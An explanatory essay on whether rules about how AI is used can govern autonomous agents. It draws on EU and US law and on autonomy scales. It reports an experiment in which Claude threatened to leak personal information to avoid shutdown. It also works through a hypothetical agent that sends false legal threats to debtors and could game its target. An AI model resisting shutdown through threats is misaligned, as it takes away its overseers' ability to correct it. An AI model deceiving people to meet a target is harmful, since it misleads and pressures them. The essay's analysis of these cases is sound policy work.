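# Can regulating how people use AI keep pace with systems that act with fewer human commands?

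## What can AI law regulate, and what is autonomy?

AI regulation consists of the laws and official rules that govern how companies build artificial intelligence and how people and organisations use it. Much of it applies when someone uses an AI system for a particular purpose, such as choosing whom to hire, or in a particular setting, such as a school. This use-based regulation is based on the assumption that a person decides what the system does. The assumption fits AI agents less well, because they work toward a goal over many steps and choose most of those steps themselves. How much less well it fits depends on what the law applies to and what kind of freedom the agent has.

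### From the developer to the person affected

Suppose a company, the developer, trains a model that can read documents, write, and operate other software. A recruitment firm, the deployer, connects the model to its applicant files, adds its own instructions and runs the result as a screening service. One of the firm's recruiters, the user, asks the service for the five best candidates for an accounting job. An applicant who never used the system gets a rejection. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, call such a person the recipient, and they note that the chain from developer to recipient can include several deployers, working one after another or side by side.

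These parties know very different things. The developer knows the model's limitations and the ways in which it tends to fail, but has no idea that a recruiter will use it on accountants. The deployer is often smaller and less technically capable, yet it customises the model for the very setting in which harm can occur. The recruiter understands the vacancy and may never hear of a defect that the developer found months earlier. Reed and colleagues infer that a law which puts the whole burden on one party makes that party liable for things outside its knowledge and control. They would still leave the main responsibility with the organisation that uses the AI in its regulated business, and add duties further up the chain. (Microsoft funded the study, so the conclusion at least does not flatter the sponsor.)

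The EU's AI Act uses some of the same words differently. Under its definitions, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, a "provider" is whoever develops an AI system or a general-purpose model and puts it on the market or into service under their own name. A general-purpose model is one that can do many different tasks and be built into many products. A "deployer" is whoever uses a system under their own authority, other than for personal purposes. The recruitment firm is therefore the provider of the screening system and also a deployer, because its own staff use it. The company that trained the model is the model's provider. Anyone reading the Act alongside the academic literature needs to check who "deployer" refers to in each text.

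### Four places where a law can attach

California's Senate Bill 947, the "No Robo Bosses Act", regulates how employers use automated systems. Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026) reports that Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September. It takes effect on 1 July 2027, according to Employment Practices Solutions' *No Robo Bosses (SB 947)* (2026). The law bars employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or dismiss workers. Where an employer relies primarily on such a system, a human must corroborate the decision with relevant supporting information. The office of Sen. McNerney, the bill's author, said in a statement that "AI must remain a tool controlled by humans". The rule applies whichever model the software runs on, but it doesn't cover the same software when it is used for a task such as writing a staff newsletter.

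Under the AI Act, the provider of a general-purpose model must document how it trained and tested the model and pass information to the companies that build on it, whatever they intend to build. This information is bound to be generic because, as Reed and colleagues observe, a developer can hardly predict how a bank's risks in Frankfurt will differ from its risks in London. If a model matches the most advanced ones and its risks could spread widely, its provider has extra duties to evaluate it and report incidents. These extra duties depend on what the model can do, regardless of its intended use, though model-based rules often use training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used in training) as a stand-in for capability.

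A law can also regulate the company that develops AI. Senate Bill 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, strengthens safety and disclosure requirements for AI companies, as Konnath (2025) reported in *Newsom Signs AI Law Requiring Guardrails, More Disclosures*. It requires safety protocols for large "frontier" models, the most advanced ones, to prevent catastrophic harm, according to *The California tech bills passed in session's final hours*, a news report on McNerney's website. A safety protocol governs how the company works, so it can apply before any customer has a product to use.

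The clearest rules on an agent's own actions concern driverless cars. California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026) sets out a procedure, in effect since 1 July, that lets a police officer who sees a driverless car apparently break a traffic law issue a notice to the manufacturer. The manufacturer must send the notice to the state's motor vehicle department within 72 hours, or 24 if the officer marked the driving as dangerous, and can lose its permit if it doesn't. Nobody has to establish what the passenger wanted or how capable the software is. According to the Miami Herald, the department's reasoning is that the manufacturer is responsible for correcting the behaviour.

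### What triggers a rule, and who must obey it

What triggers a rule is a separate question from who must comply with it. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, distinguish a rule's trigger from its substance. They favour a trigger based on the company itself, such as its research spending, but they also describe a law that would apply when a model had certain properties and would then cover company activities unrelated to that model.

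Even so, they write that use-based rules burden developers only indirectly, although their own main example would have placed duties directly on developers. Texas House Bill 1709, which legislators considered until March 2025, would have applied when AI was used to make decisions with a material impact on people's access to jobs or to services such as banking. It would have required risk management plans and impact assessments from developers, distributors and users alike.

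Similarly, under the AI Act, an agent that summarises internal documents may carry few duties, according to AAIF's guide for people who build agents, *The EU AI Act and the new rules for building AI agents*. If the same agent is connected to hiring records and asked to rank applicants, it may become "high-risk", the class with the heaviest duties short of a ban. Many of those duties fall on the provider, but the provider can change. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026), a company becomes a system's provider in law if it makes the system high-risk by changing its intended purpose, meaning the use specified by the original provider. Since *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July, the original provider must help the new one, for instance by handing over technical documentation and describing known failure modes, unless it clearly specified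 that nobody should adapt the system for high-risk use.

A legislature could also base a deployer's duties on the model it uses. For example, the law might require hospitals to do a security review before they connect patient records to any model that scores above a set mark on a hacking test.

Objections to use-based regulation are easier to judge if we separate the question of who has a duty from the question of what triggers it. A legislature can answer the objection that developers bear too little responsibility by giving them duties, without changing the trigger. The objection that nobody can foresee what people will use an agent for applies to the trigger itself, so moving the duty from one company to another doesn't answer it.

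### Before harm and after it

Some rules apply before anything goes wrong. The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets up certification for self-driving vehicles and their operators, including what Reed and colleagues describe as effectively a driving test for the vehicle. The AI Act similarly requires developers of high-risk systems to show that the systems are safe before anyone uses them, but these duties do not start until December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

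Other rules are enforced only after a violation. In October 2026, New York enacted a law that lists a dozen "unsafe" features that companion chatbots, which hold personal conversations with their users, must not show to a child. The state attorney general can sue developers that break the law, and the penalties can include damages, shutting down the chatbot and destroying data, according to Levy's *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026). California combines both approaches for the same products. Its Senate Bill 1119 requires independent child safety audits and also lets a child who suffers actual harm sue, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026).

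*Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House wants lawsuits rather than new rules to keep AI safe, while experts warn that US law may not cover agents that go rogue. Approval in advance and lawsuits afterwards are both difficult when a system picks its own steps. Someone has to predict roughly what the system will do before approving it. To win damages, a victim needs a person or company whose conduct the law can connect to the harm, and money does little for the victim if the harm is irreversible.

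### What makes a system an agent

The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* acknowledges that EU law does not define AI agents. The Commission sees broad agreement that an agent, at minimum, takes in input from its environment and carries out actions that may affect that environment. It considers the Act's definition of an AI system, which includes machines with "varying levels of autonomy", broad enough to cover agents. Gardhouse and colleagues define agents more narrowly, as systems that independently take actions to pursue complex goals with limited human oversight. A coding assistant that edits a file only when the programmer presses a key would meet the Commission's description but probably not theirs. The narrower definition is more useful here because systems that act only on command pose few problems for rules on how people use AI.

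Gardhouse and colleagues open with an experiment in which the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run a small office vending machine. Claude was told to stock items employees would want, set prices, manage inventory and make a profit. It found suppliers and adjusted the stock to what people liked. It also sold novelty metal cubes below cost, gave steep discounts to employees who asked for them, and ended the month at a loss.

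Anthropic chose the goal, and Claude chose how to reach it. Reed and colleagues call the freedom to set the goal *goal autonomy* and the freedom to decide how to reach it *solution autonomy*. On their account, only the human user has goal autonomy, while the agent has solution autonomy. Solution autonomy lets the agent change its methods as new information comes in, recruit other AI systems as assistants, and act directly, for example by making payments. Its actions can therefore surprise the user.

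The boundary between the two terms is not always clear. In another Anthropic experiment that Gardhouse and colleagues describe, Claude worked inside a simulated company with a broad goal, such as promoting US industrial competitiveness. It read in internal emails that the leadership planned to shut it down, reasoned that it could not pursue its goal while offline, and threatened to disclose personal information unless the company cancelled the shutdown. Strictly speaking, this was solution autonomy, since humans had set the goal. But staying online also functioned as a goal, and no human had set it. The vaguer the instruction, the more goals an agent sets for itself while working out how to follow it. Because this was a simulation, it does not show how often agents do such things at work.

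### Five levels of user involvement

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define autonomy from the user's side, as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without user involvement, and grade it on a scale. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces such scales back to a ten-level one for remotely operated undersea equipment; the levels of driving automation are a better-known example. Feng and colleagues illustrate their scale with a single agent that has the same model, tools and computer at every level. The user asks it to help work out how generative AI has affected the US economy since ChatGPT came out in 2022.

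| Level | User's role | How the work goes | How the user can step in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and does the research; the agent suggests search terms, summarises reports and completes code | The user controls the whole workflow |
| 2 | Collaborator | The agent drafts a plan, the user edits it, and they divide the tasks | The user can take over the agent's work at any time |
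| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads, and asks which literature to explore and whether its references are reliable | The user can pause the agent and request changes, but may be unable to take over |
| 4 | Approver | The agent picks datasets and a report format, and comes back for passwords or a sign-off | The user approves or refuses |
| 5 | Observer | The agent does everything and works around obstacles | The user can read the activity log or switch the agent off |

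Only the user's role changes from row to row, and Feng and colleagues conclude that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. A very capable agent can still consult its user before every action, while a weak one that only does arithmetic can run unattended in the background. This is encouraging for lawmakers, because a law could in principle require more user involvement without changing what the model can do.

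However, an agent's autonomy level is a poor guide to how dangerous it is. Feng and colleagues compare a level 5 agent that earns money on its own with a level 4 agent that needs one simple approval to do the same, and they judge the risks to be similar. They also worry that approvers stop paying attention and approve requests without checking them. The same number can also mean different things on different scales. On one scale in *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of rival definitions and scales, the AI is the human's consultant at level 2, while on Feng and colleagues' scale the human is the AI's consultant at level 3. A statute about "level 3 agents" would have to specify which scale it uses.

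### What "fewer human commands" can mean

An AI system that acts with fewer human commands may be getting fewer instructions, asking for fewer approvals, or working with less monitoring. These do not always change together. In the example above, the user types the same opening request at every level. As the level rises, the user gives fewer further directions, and at level 5 the user no longer gives approvals but can still follow the work in the log. A bank could instead have a manager approve every payment that an agent proposes, but have nobody check the hundred steps in between.

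Laws differ in which forms of human involvement they require. SB 947 requires something close to approval, because a human has to corroborate a dismissal that rests primarily on an automated system. The AI Act will require organisations that use high-risk systems to monitor them and keep logs, among other duties, but an organisation could meet the monitoring and logging requirements with an agent that never asks permission. Neither rule specifies how detailed the original instruction must be, and if the goal is as loose as "make a profit", most of the decisions still have to be made after the human has given it.

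## Why regulate how AI is used?

Venture capitalists, open-source programmers and academics who distrust the AI industry's bigger claims have all argued that the law should concentrate on how people use AI. According to Ball and Ramakrishnan, advocates hope this approach will leave developers free to experiment without licences or large numbers of technical standards. The advocates' arguments vary a good deal in strength, as do their stakes in the outcome.

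### The same model in different settings

In *Why Context, Not Compute, is the Key to AI Governance*, Frazier and Reddie (2025) compare two streets. On one, experienced drivers take big Ford pickups along at 10 mph. On the other, inexperienced teenagers drive small Fiats at 90 mph. The pickup is the more dangerous machine, but almost anyone would rather cross the first street. Frazier and Reddie conclude that AI rules should depend on the setting and purpose of use, and on whether the model's training data suit them. For example, a medical model trained mostly on data from North American hospitals may do badly with records from rural clinics in sub-Saharan Africa.

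*AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, gives a real example. The health software company Epic built a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate when Epic validated it internally, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of sepsis cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly detecting cases where a doctor already suspected an infection.

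A year earlier, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) had made a bolder claim, at least about deliberate misuse. In *AI safety is not a model property*, they point out that a phishing email is an ordinary email that mentions an urgent deadline and asks the reader to click on a link. The malicious part is the page behind the link, which the model never sees, so the only way to make a model refuse phishing is to make it refuse to write emails. They argue that biology works similarly, because most of what a would-be bioterrorist needs to ask concerns ordinary laboratory work. A model that had to be certain of never helping one would have to turn away every bioengineer.

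They would therefore put the main defences where attackers use the output. Email scanners and lists of malicious web addresses stop phishing whether a person or a machine wrote the message. Developers and outside experts should still attack models to find their weaknesses, but mainly as an early warning of what criminals will soon be able to do.

The essay's title doesn't settle the case for use-based regulation, though advocates sometimes cite it as if it did. Narayanan and Kapoor say their argument applies less strongly to accidents than to misuse. They accept that some outputs, such as sexual images of children, are harmful whatever anyone does with them, and that models should refuse to produce them. They want anyone who hosts a model to monitor and report misuse, which would put a duty on the companies that run AI. They also concede that downstream defences "impose a great cost on the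 rest of society".

Cullen O'Keefe replied in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (2024) that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or setting, and that blanket statements against either are unhelpful. This seems right. No model can be made impossible to misuse, but a refusal that stops many amateurs is still worth having. The phishing example also works because writing the email is the easy part of the crime. If the model produces the hard part, such as a working attack on an unpatched flaw, there may be no scanner to catch it later.

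Some of the evidence is also dated. Narayanan and Kapoor rated the added risk from open models that find software flaws as low, but they were writing about the models of early 2024. The Trump administration revoked public access to Anthropic's Fable model in June 2026 because of security fears, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026). The low estimate from 2024 is now weak evidence about current models, although the government's fears don't prove that Fable was dangerous.

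A commentary in Fortune (2026) argues that to certify a model in advance, regulators would have to anticipate every harmful task, tool and context, including tools that don't exist yet. It calls for continuous evaluation in real use instead. This is a persuasive objection to relying on tests alone, but it doesn't show that tests are useless. A drug trial catches some bad drugs even though it can't include every kind of patient.

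### Hammers, email and medicines

In *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, Perault (2025) argues that the law has usually regulated what people do with a technology rather than how it is made. If someone attacks a person with a hammer, the police arrest the attacker, and legislators don't regulate hammer factories. Perault also cites the internet, whose growth Congress encouraged with a 1992 Act that placed no requirements on TCP/IP, the protocol that computers use to exchange data, or on the protocols behind websites and email. Developers could build what they liked, but anyone who broke the law was held responsible.

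Perault adds that existing laws prohibit most of the harm people could do with AI, because statutes on fraud, civil rights, competition and deceptive trade have no exception for AI. Where enforcement falls short, he would give prosecutors technical training and help agencies share information. He thinks duties based on "the math" behind a model would slow developers down without making it easier to convict people of fraud.

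The history is selective, though, because it leaves out the legal duties of manufacturers. If a manufacturing defect makes the head fly off a hammer, anyone it injures can sue the manufacturer. Drug companies need approval from the US Food and Drug Administration before selling a new medicine, and aircraft makers need a certificate for each design. American carmakers certify their own vehicles, but they have to meet federal safety standards and recall defective cars. The pickups and Fiats in Frazier and Reddie's example are subject to the same speed limit, but their makers also had to satisfy safety rules before anyone drove them.

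Legislators tend to regulate how a product is made when its maker can find a danger that the buyer can't, or when one mistake could kill many people. A hammer's dangers are obvious to anyone. An advanced AI model has many ordinary uses, like a hammer, but as with a medicine, its developer may know of failures that nobody further down the chain can see. Comparing AI with tools doesn't show which similarity should count for more.

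Email is also an awkward example for Perault. The original protocol had no built-in way to check who had sent a message, and the scanners that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend exist partly to make up for that. Nobody knows whether regulation would have produced a better protocol, and it could easily have produced a worse one. But leaving the makers alone had a downside, because email users have had to deal with the missing check ever since.

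Perault works for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies and would gain from lighter duties on them. His colleague Martin Casado said at an event covered by Fortune (2024), "I'm a venture capitalist, so clearly I've got a bias, right?" Johnston (2026), in *Andreessen Horowitz is shaping AI policy*, writes that the firm helped launch a $100 million political fund and pushed successfully for an executive order against state AI laws. Johnston writes for the Midas Project, a critic of the firm, and his article surveys what he considers its most notorious investments. The firm's interests are a reason to look for the hammer argument from people with less money at stake, though they don't make the argument wrong.

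### Use and conduct

Taken literally, the hammer argument supports rules on conduct rather than rules on the use of AI. Rules on conduct prohibit an act, such as fraud, whatever technology the person uses. Dean Ball distinguished them from rules on models and rules on use in *What GPT-4o illustrates about AI Regulation*, a newsletter post from May 2024. He favoured rules on conduct, with updates to existing law where AI makes new crimes possible.

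Ball's example was a demonstration in which an OpenAI researcher pointed a phone camera at his own face and asked GPT-4o to guess his emotional state. The EU's AI Act prohibits using AI to infer people's emotions in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons. A teacher may lawfully conclude from a pupil's face that the pupil is bored, and Ball saw no obvious reason why ChatGPT shouldn't be allowed to do the same. He also thought that legislators who regulate uses must worry about every possible use of a general-purpose technology, while standards of human conduct change slowly.

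The scale of monitoring is a decent reason to ban software that reads employees' emotions. A manager notices one frown and forgets it, but software connected to cameras can watch every employee all day and keep the results, at almost no cost. Legislators can reasonably object to the software without objecting to the manager. The same reasoning supports California's SB 947, which covers automated dismissals and leaves other dismissals to ordinary employment law.

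Ball was answering Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, who had argued that regulating by "use" or "risk" sounds friendly to markets but often reaches much further than a rule on a specific technology. In what is evidently his reply beneath the post, Hammond agreed that conduct rules would improve on the EU's approach, but pointed out that they are still broader than a rule for a few leading laboratories. He has a point about scope, since a hiring rule covers every employer that buys the software, while a rule for the most advanced models might cover only a handful of companies.

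The US Federal Trade Commission's ban on fake product reviews is an example of a rule that regulates conduct. *Why the DEFIANCE Act and FTC Ban on Fake Product Reviews*, an article from the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, praises the commission for not regulating the makers of AI models. A model can hardly tell a real customer who wants help writing an honest review from a spammer who wants a hundred fake ones.

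A year after the GPT-4o post, Ball was less satisfied with this division of labour. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) still wants the authorities to prosecute people who misuse AI. But he imagines criminals using AI to commit 10,000 successful frauds in a day. The police would have to respond to each one, while the model's developer might face no consequences and have little or no duty to prevent the next 10,000. He calls it "fundamentally unjust" to rely entirely on enforcement after the fact, at the taxpayer's expense. The problem is the volume of crime, which would arise even if a human approved every message.

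### Published weights

A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and anyone with a copy and enough hardware can run the model. Some developers publish their models' weights. Nobody can recall the copies, and Ball notes that people who hold the weights can often remove a model's safeguards with very little computing power. A developer could follow every rule and still be unable to control what a stranger does with the download, and a developer in another country might ignore the rules altogether. Advocates of use-based regulation conclude that rules on models restrain only the companies that comply, and that the law should target the person who commits the crime.

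This is a good argument against any rule that relies on a developer to control a model after publication, but a weak one against rules that apply earlier. If nobody can undo a release, the last chance to check the model is just before it. Tech Policy Press' *How to Regulate Unsecured Open-Source AI* takes this view and proposes thresholds so that restrictions apply only to the more dangerous models. The fact that some people will break a rule is also not a reason to abandon it, just as we keep laws against fraud even though fraudsters break them. Only a few firms build the most advanced models, which Ball thinks makes them easier for regulators to observe than millions of users.

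Foreign developers are the harder problem, because an American statute can't stop a Chinese company from putting weights online. In July 2026, Masnick (2026) reported in Techdirt that the Trump administration had considered banning or limiting open-weight models, and that Nvidia, which sells the chips such models run on, had organised an open letter against the idea. OpenAI and Google signed only after their absence drew attention. Anthropic, which has never released an open-weight model, did not sign. All of these companies have a commercial interest in the outcome.

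### Code as speech

American advocates of regulating use also have a constitutional argument, which dates from the encryption disputes of the 1990s. The US government treated strong encryption software as a weapon and required a licence to export it, which in practice covered publishing it online. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student, sued. In 1999 a panel of the federal appeals court for the western states held that his source code was expression and that the licensing scheme unconstitutionally restrained it. The full court later withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, but in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) another appeals court also held that the First Amendment protects source code. A law requiring developers to get a licence before publishing an AI model would invite the same challenge, whereas a law against using a model to defraud people punishes an act.

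The precedents give advocates less support than they would like. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a third appeals court agreed that code is speech but upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the law targeted what the program did. The argument that weights are speech is also weaker than the one for source code, because programmers write source code partly for other programmers to read, while nobody reads a model's billions of weights to learn what their author thinks.

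Rules on use can also conflict with the First Amendment, sometimes more readily than rules on development. A political video made with AI is speech, and for that reason a federal judge blocked most of a California law against deceptive election deepfakes in October 2024. The constitutional argument therefore favours laws against acts like fraud over laws about what people publish, which is a different distinction from the one between use and development. The argument applies only in the United States.

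### Regulators that know their own sector

An investment app and a social network may both use algorithms to make recommendations, but they can hurt people in different ways. In *The US Must Prioritize Use-Case AI Regulation*, Diallo (2023) argues that each agency should handle the kinds of harm it has experience with. The Securities and Exchange Commission would deal with harm from the investment app, and the Federal Trade Commission would deal with privacy violations on the social network. Diallo, a researcher on technology and human rights who has been a fellow at Harvard, has no evident financial interest in the answer.

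Her best example is the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's 2023 update to its guidance under the decades-old Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Lenders that used AI to assess applicants had to ensure that their models did not discriminate, and had to give rejected applicants a detailed explanation. Because the bureau was interpreting an existing law, nobody had to wait for Congress to define artificial intelligence. The US health privacy law has similarly governed how AI tools handle patient records, although Congress passed it long before hospitals widely used such tools.

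Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching organisation fast.ai, would also start from high-risk fields. Simon Willison's blog (2024) quotes his proposal to regulate AI in medicine, criminal justice and essential infrastructure, because it could do the most damage there. Frazier and Reddie suggest a finer-grained system, modelled on age ratings for video games. Experts would rate how well a model suits a particular field, and the rating would expire sooner in fields where data go out of date quickly. Frazier and Reddie present this as an alternative to judging models by their technical features, but the experts would still need developers to disclose what only they know: where the training data came from, how old they are and which fields they cover.

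*Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (2025) recommends basing rules on how AI is used and its impact, and only sparingly using technical measures such as computing power as stand-ins. It finds that generative AI, which produces text or images, doesn't fit the assumptions behind existing regulations about how companies train AI, what it produces and how it reaches customers. Existing laws may therefore not keep working for new kinds of AI.

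Diallo admits that several agencies may claim authority over the same product, that their rules may conflict, and that they often lack the money and experts they need. Some uses also fall between sectors. Banking and hospital regulators have no jurisdiction over someone who writes malware at home with a chatbot, and the police usually hear about it after the attack. And if a lender, a clinic and an insurer all build on one defective model, three agencies may have to separately discover a defect that the developer could have fixed once.

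### Who can afford to comply

Howard's main worry is the concentration of power. He argues that the creator of a model can't guarantee that nobody will do harm with it, any more than the developer of a web browser or a calculator can. If the law made creators liable anyway, he says, only big businesses with well-funded legal teams would dare to build general-purpose models. He had already warned in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (Howard, 2023) that licensing and surveillance of models would concentrate power in unsustainable ways. Howard has long worked on open AI software, so he too has a stake in the question, though a different one from a16z's.

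Perault makes the argument on commercial grounds, since a large company can assign dozens of lawyers to a complicated law and a startup can't. But he also observes that training a competitive model already takes massive computing resources and scarce talent, which rather weakens his case. A company that can pay for those can probably pay somebody to write a safety protocol. The developers who can't are those who adapt free models or train small ones, and a legislature can exempt them. California's SB 53, for example, requires published safety protocols only from frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

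Exemptions need to be updated over time. Ball points out that a fixed threshold for advanced models will cover more models every year as today's most advanced capabilities become ordinary, and will eventually apply to smaller firms that may be unable to comply. This is a reason to update the threshold or choose a better one, and Ball prefers to regulate based on the features of the company.

The size of the burden on startups is unclear. Ramaswamy and Perault (2026) complain in *The Evidence Gap* that judges who have to weigh the costs and benefits of state laws almost never have the data to do it well. If so, everyone else, including a16z, should also be cautious about estimating those costs.

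### Where the advocates stand after 2026

The firm softened its position before the security scares of 2026. a16z's *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation* went to Congress in December 2025, a week after President Trump signed his order against state AI laws, according to The Daily Upside's *Silicon Valley's Most Prestigious VC Pitches AI Regulatory Ideas to Congress*. Its first recommendation is still to punish harmful uses. But it also suggests that a federal office could test models for dangerous capabilities, such as helping with biological or nuclear attacks and "the ability to evade human control". It also suggests that developers of base models disclose basic facts, such as the model's intended uses and the period its training data covers, with an exemption for less powerful models. Those disclosures would be a very light form of developer-side regulation with a model-based trigger.

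a16z has since kept the same position. In the podcast episode *How Should AI Be Regulated?*, a16z's Casado, Ramaswamy and Perault argue that rules on development are hard to define and easy to evade, and that legislators should regulate only harmful uses until they better understand what risk AI adds. In July 2026, a month after the government cut off public access to Fable, the firm published "AI Doesn't Need New Rules Yet", a conversation in which Sinofsky, Jaffee and Puccini (2026) discuss whether existing laws already cover many of the risks people attribute to AI.

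Ball has moved much further, for reasons that predate 2026. His 2025 paper argues that even well-designed use-based regulation is insufficient, though he states explicitly that he is not arguing against it. He proposes that private bodies, supervised by government, certify developers who volunteer, and that those developers be protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse. He then joined the White House, where he was the main staff author of the administration's AI Action Plan, as Mounk notes in *Dean Ball on Who Should Control AI*. Politicians have also turned towards developers. In November 2026, Hashim, Irwin and Ford reported in *Policy can still work on short timelines* on proposals in California for emergency shutdowns and independent monitors at AI laboratories.

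## Which assumptions behind use rules does autonomy weaken?

Perault's hammer argument works because a hammer doesn't swing itself, so there is always a person to blame. The UK government took the same side in July 2022, when it adopted the principle that "we should regulate the use of AI rather than the technology itself", as Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025), in *From Turing to Tomorrow*, recount. ChatGPT came out four months later. Critics who think that autonomy undermines this approach rely, more or less explicitly, on an argument with three premises:

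1. A rule on use prevents harm by changing what a person decides to do.
2. It can do so only if that person knows that the harmful act is coming and is able to prevent it.
3. The more solution autonomy a system has, the more the person chooses only the goal, while the system chooses the means.

If all three are true, then as solution autonomy grows, fewer harmful acts follow from a decision that the rule can change.

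The claim that use rules prevent fewer unlawful acts when AI acts autonomously has to mean that they prevent a smaller share. Suppose a company's staff would send 100 unlawful letters a year, and a rule stops 80 of them. An agent that replaces the staff would send ten, and the rule would stop two. The rule would then stop 20% of the letters instead of 80%, but people would receive eight unlawful letters instead of 20. The argument is about how well use rules work and doesn't imply that agents do more harm than people.

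### A furniture shop's debtors

Suppose a law says that businesses using AI to collect debts may not threaten legal action that they can't take or don't intend to take. (US federal law already bans debt collectors from making such threats, with or without AI.) A furniture shop that sells on credit has 2,000 overdue accounts, almost all for less than $5,000, and it never sues over debts that small.

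In the simplest case, a shop clerk asks a chatbot for a firm letter to a man who owes the shop $900. The draft includes a warning that the shop will go to court on Friday. The clerk reads the draft and sends it.

Now suppose the shop buys an agent that works through the accounts and writes 300 letters a day, and the clerk must approve each one. In a seven-and-a-half-hour day, she has 90 seconds per letter.

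Finally, suppose the manager connects the agent to the accounts and the email system and gives it a single instruction to cut overdue accounts by 20% by the end of the quarter. The agent tries friendly reminders, then instalment plans. It compares the results, finds that debtors pay fastest after an email that mentions a court date, and sends such an email to 1,400 people overnight.

| Arrangement | Who intended a false threat? | Who foresaw it? | Who could have stopped it? |
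|---|---|---|---|
| The clerk sends a draft | The clerk, who knew that the shop wouldn't sue | The clerk | The clerk, by deleting a sentence |
| The clerk approves each letter | The clerk, if she noticed the threat; otherwise nobody | Perhaps nobody, though the shop could have predicted that a hurried clerk would miss some threats | The clerk, if she had time to check; the shop, by giving her more time |
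| The agent pursues the 20% target | Nobody; the manager wanted only the reduction | Nobody foresaw this email, though false threats are a familiar abuse in debt collection | The manager, by limiting beforehand what the agent could send; nobody at the moment of sending |

When the clerk uses the chatbot, the rule works as its drafters would hope, because it gives her a reason to delete the sentence. When she approves letters in bulk, the rule works mainly through her employer. She can't tell from the letter alone whether the threat is false, because that depends on the shop's plans, so she needs time to open the file. Reed and colleagues hold the regulated firm responsible for preventing rubber-stamping, through training and better procedures. This seems fair, because the shop sets the quota.

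Under the 20% target, the rule still gives the manager a reason to be careful, but he has to guard in advance against an email that nobody has seen. He also has to foresee what else the agent might do. It could have hit the target by moving the due dates so that fewer accounts counted as overdue. If it had access to the court's online filing system, it could even have made its threats true by suing everyone. A manager who was worried about false threats might not have thought of either.

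### Does a rule have to work through a person?

Legislators might prefer to influence the agent directly, as they influence a broker who fears losing her licence. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) explains why this is difficult. It compares AI agents with the human agents long studied by lawyers and economists, who act on behalf of another person, called the principal. Principals control human agents through incentives, monitoring and enforcement. For example, a chief executive gets a share of the profits, auditors check the accounts, and serious misconduct can lead to dismissal or prison.

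By default, an AI agent doesn't value money, liberty or its reputation. A developer could try to make it value them, but an agent that cared about its own money would have a conflict of interest with its user, and one that cared about its freedom would have a reason to resist being switched off. Kolt adds that AI agents often fail through incompetence rather than disloyalty, and a bonus can't fix incompetence. That was truer in January 2025, when he wrote it, than it is now. It also doesn't describe the furniture shop's agent, which was too effective at getting people to pay.

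The first premise therefore holds for now: a penalty has to fall on a person or a company to have any effect. However, the decision a rule changes doesn't have to be about the harmful act itself. A school breaks the EU's ban on inferring pupils' emotions when it uses a system for that purpose, whatever else the system goes on to do. If the school knows what it is buying, autonomy doesn't weaken the ban. Autonomy can weaken it when the agent chooses the forbidden purpose as a means to something else, as when a head teacher asks it to improve attention in class and it begins to analyse faces through the classroom cameras.

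### Knowing about a harm and being able to prevent it

Reed and colleagues observe that regulators assume a firm can predict the risks of its own activity, control them, and explain afterwards what went wrong. They cite the legal scholars Fraser and Suzor, who argue that accountability makes sense only if the same party has knowledge and control at the same time. With an autonomous system, a firm may have neither. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a panel of lawyers and academics chaired by the senior judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, defined autonomy in similar terms in its draft statement on liability for AI harms. As Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* summarises it, the draft calls a technology autonomous if its output is unpredictable, its reasoning is opaque and its user has limited power to control what it produces. The taskforce published its final statement on 7 July 2026, according to Freshfields'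 *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026).

But the second premise requires more knowledge than the law usually does. *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper by the Law Commission, which recommends law reforms in England and Wales, describes a hypothetical household robot that injures a baby while cleaning. The robot has passed an enormous number of safety tests, and nobody can work out why it injured the baby. The makers might argue that they couldn't have foreseen the injury. The commission replies that in negligence law even a very small risk can be foreseeable, and that nobody needs to have foreseen exactly how the harm would happen. A robot that moves around the same rooms as a baby could obviously hurt the baby somehow.

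The taskforce similarly concluded that developers or deployers would very probably be liable for a system's autonomous acts "unless acts of the kind in question were unforeseeable", as quoted in Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems*. False threats are certainly the kind of thing a debt-collection agent might produce, so the furniture shop's manager couldn't escape liability by saying he had never imagined this particular email.

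A more accurate premise would be that the person must be able to foresee the kind of harm and have a workable way to reduce it. Even this leaves a gap, because if the robot's makers took every reasonable precaution, they weren't negligent, but the baby is still hurt.

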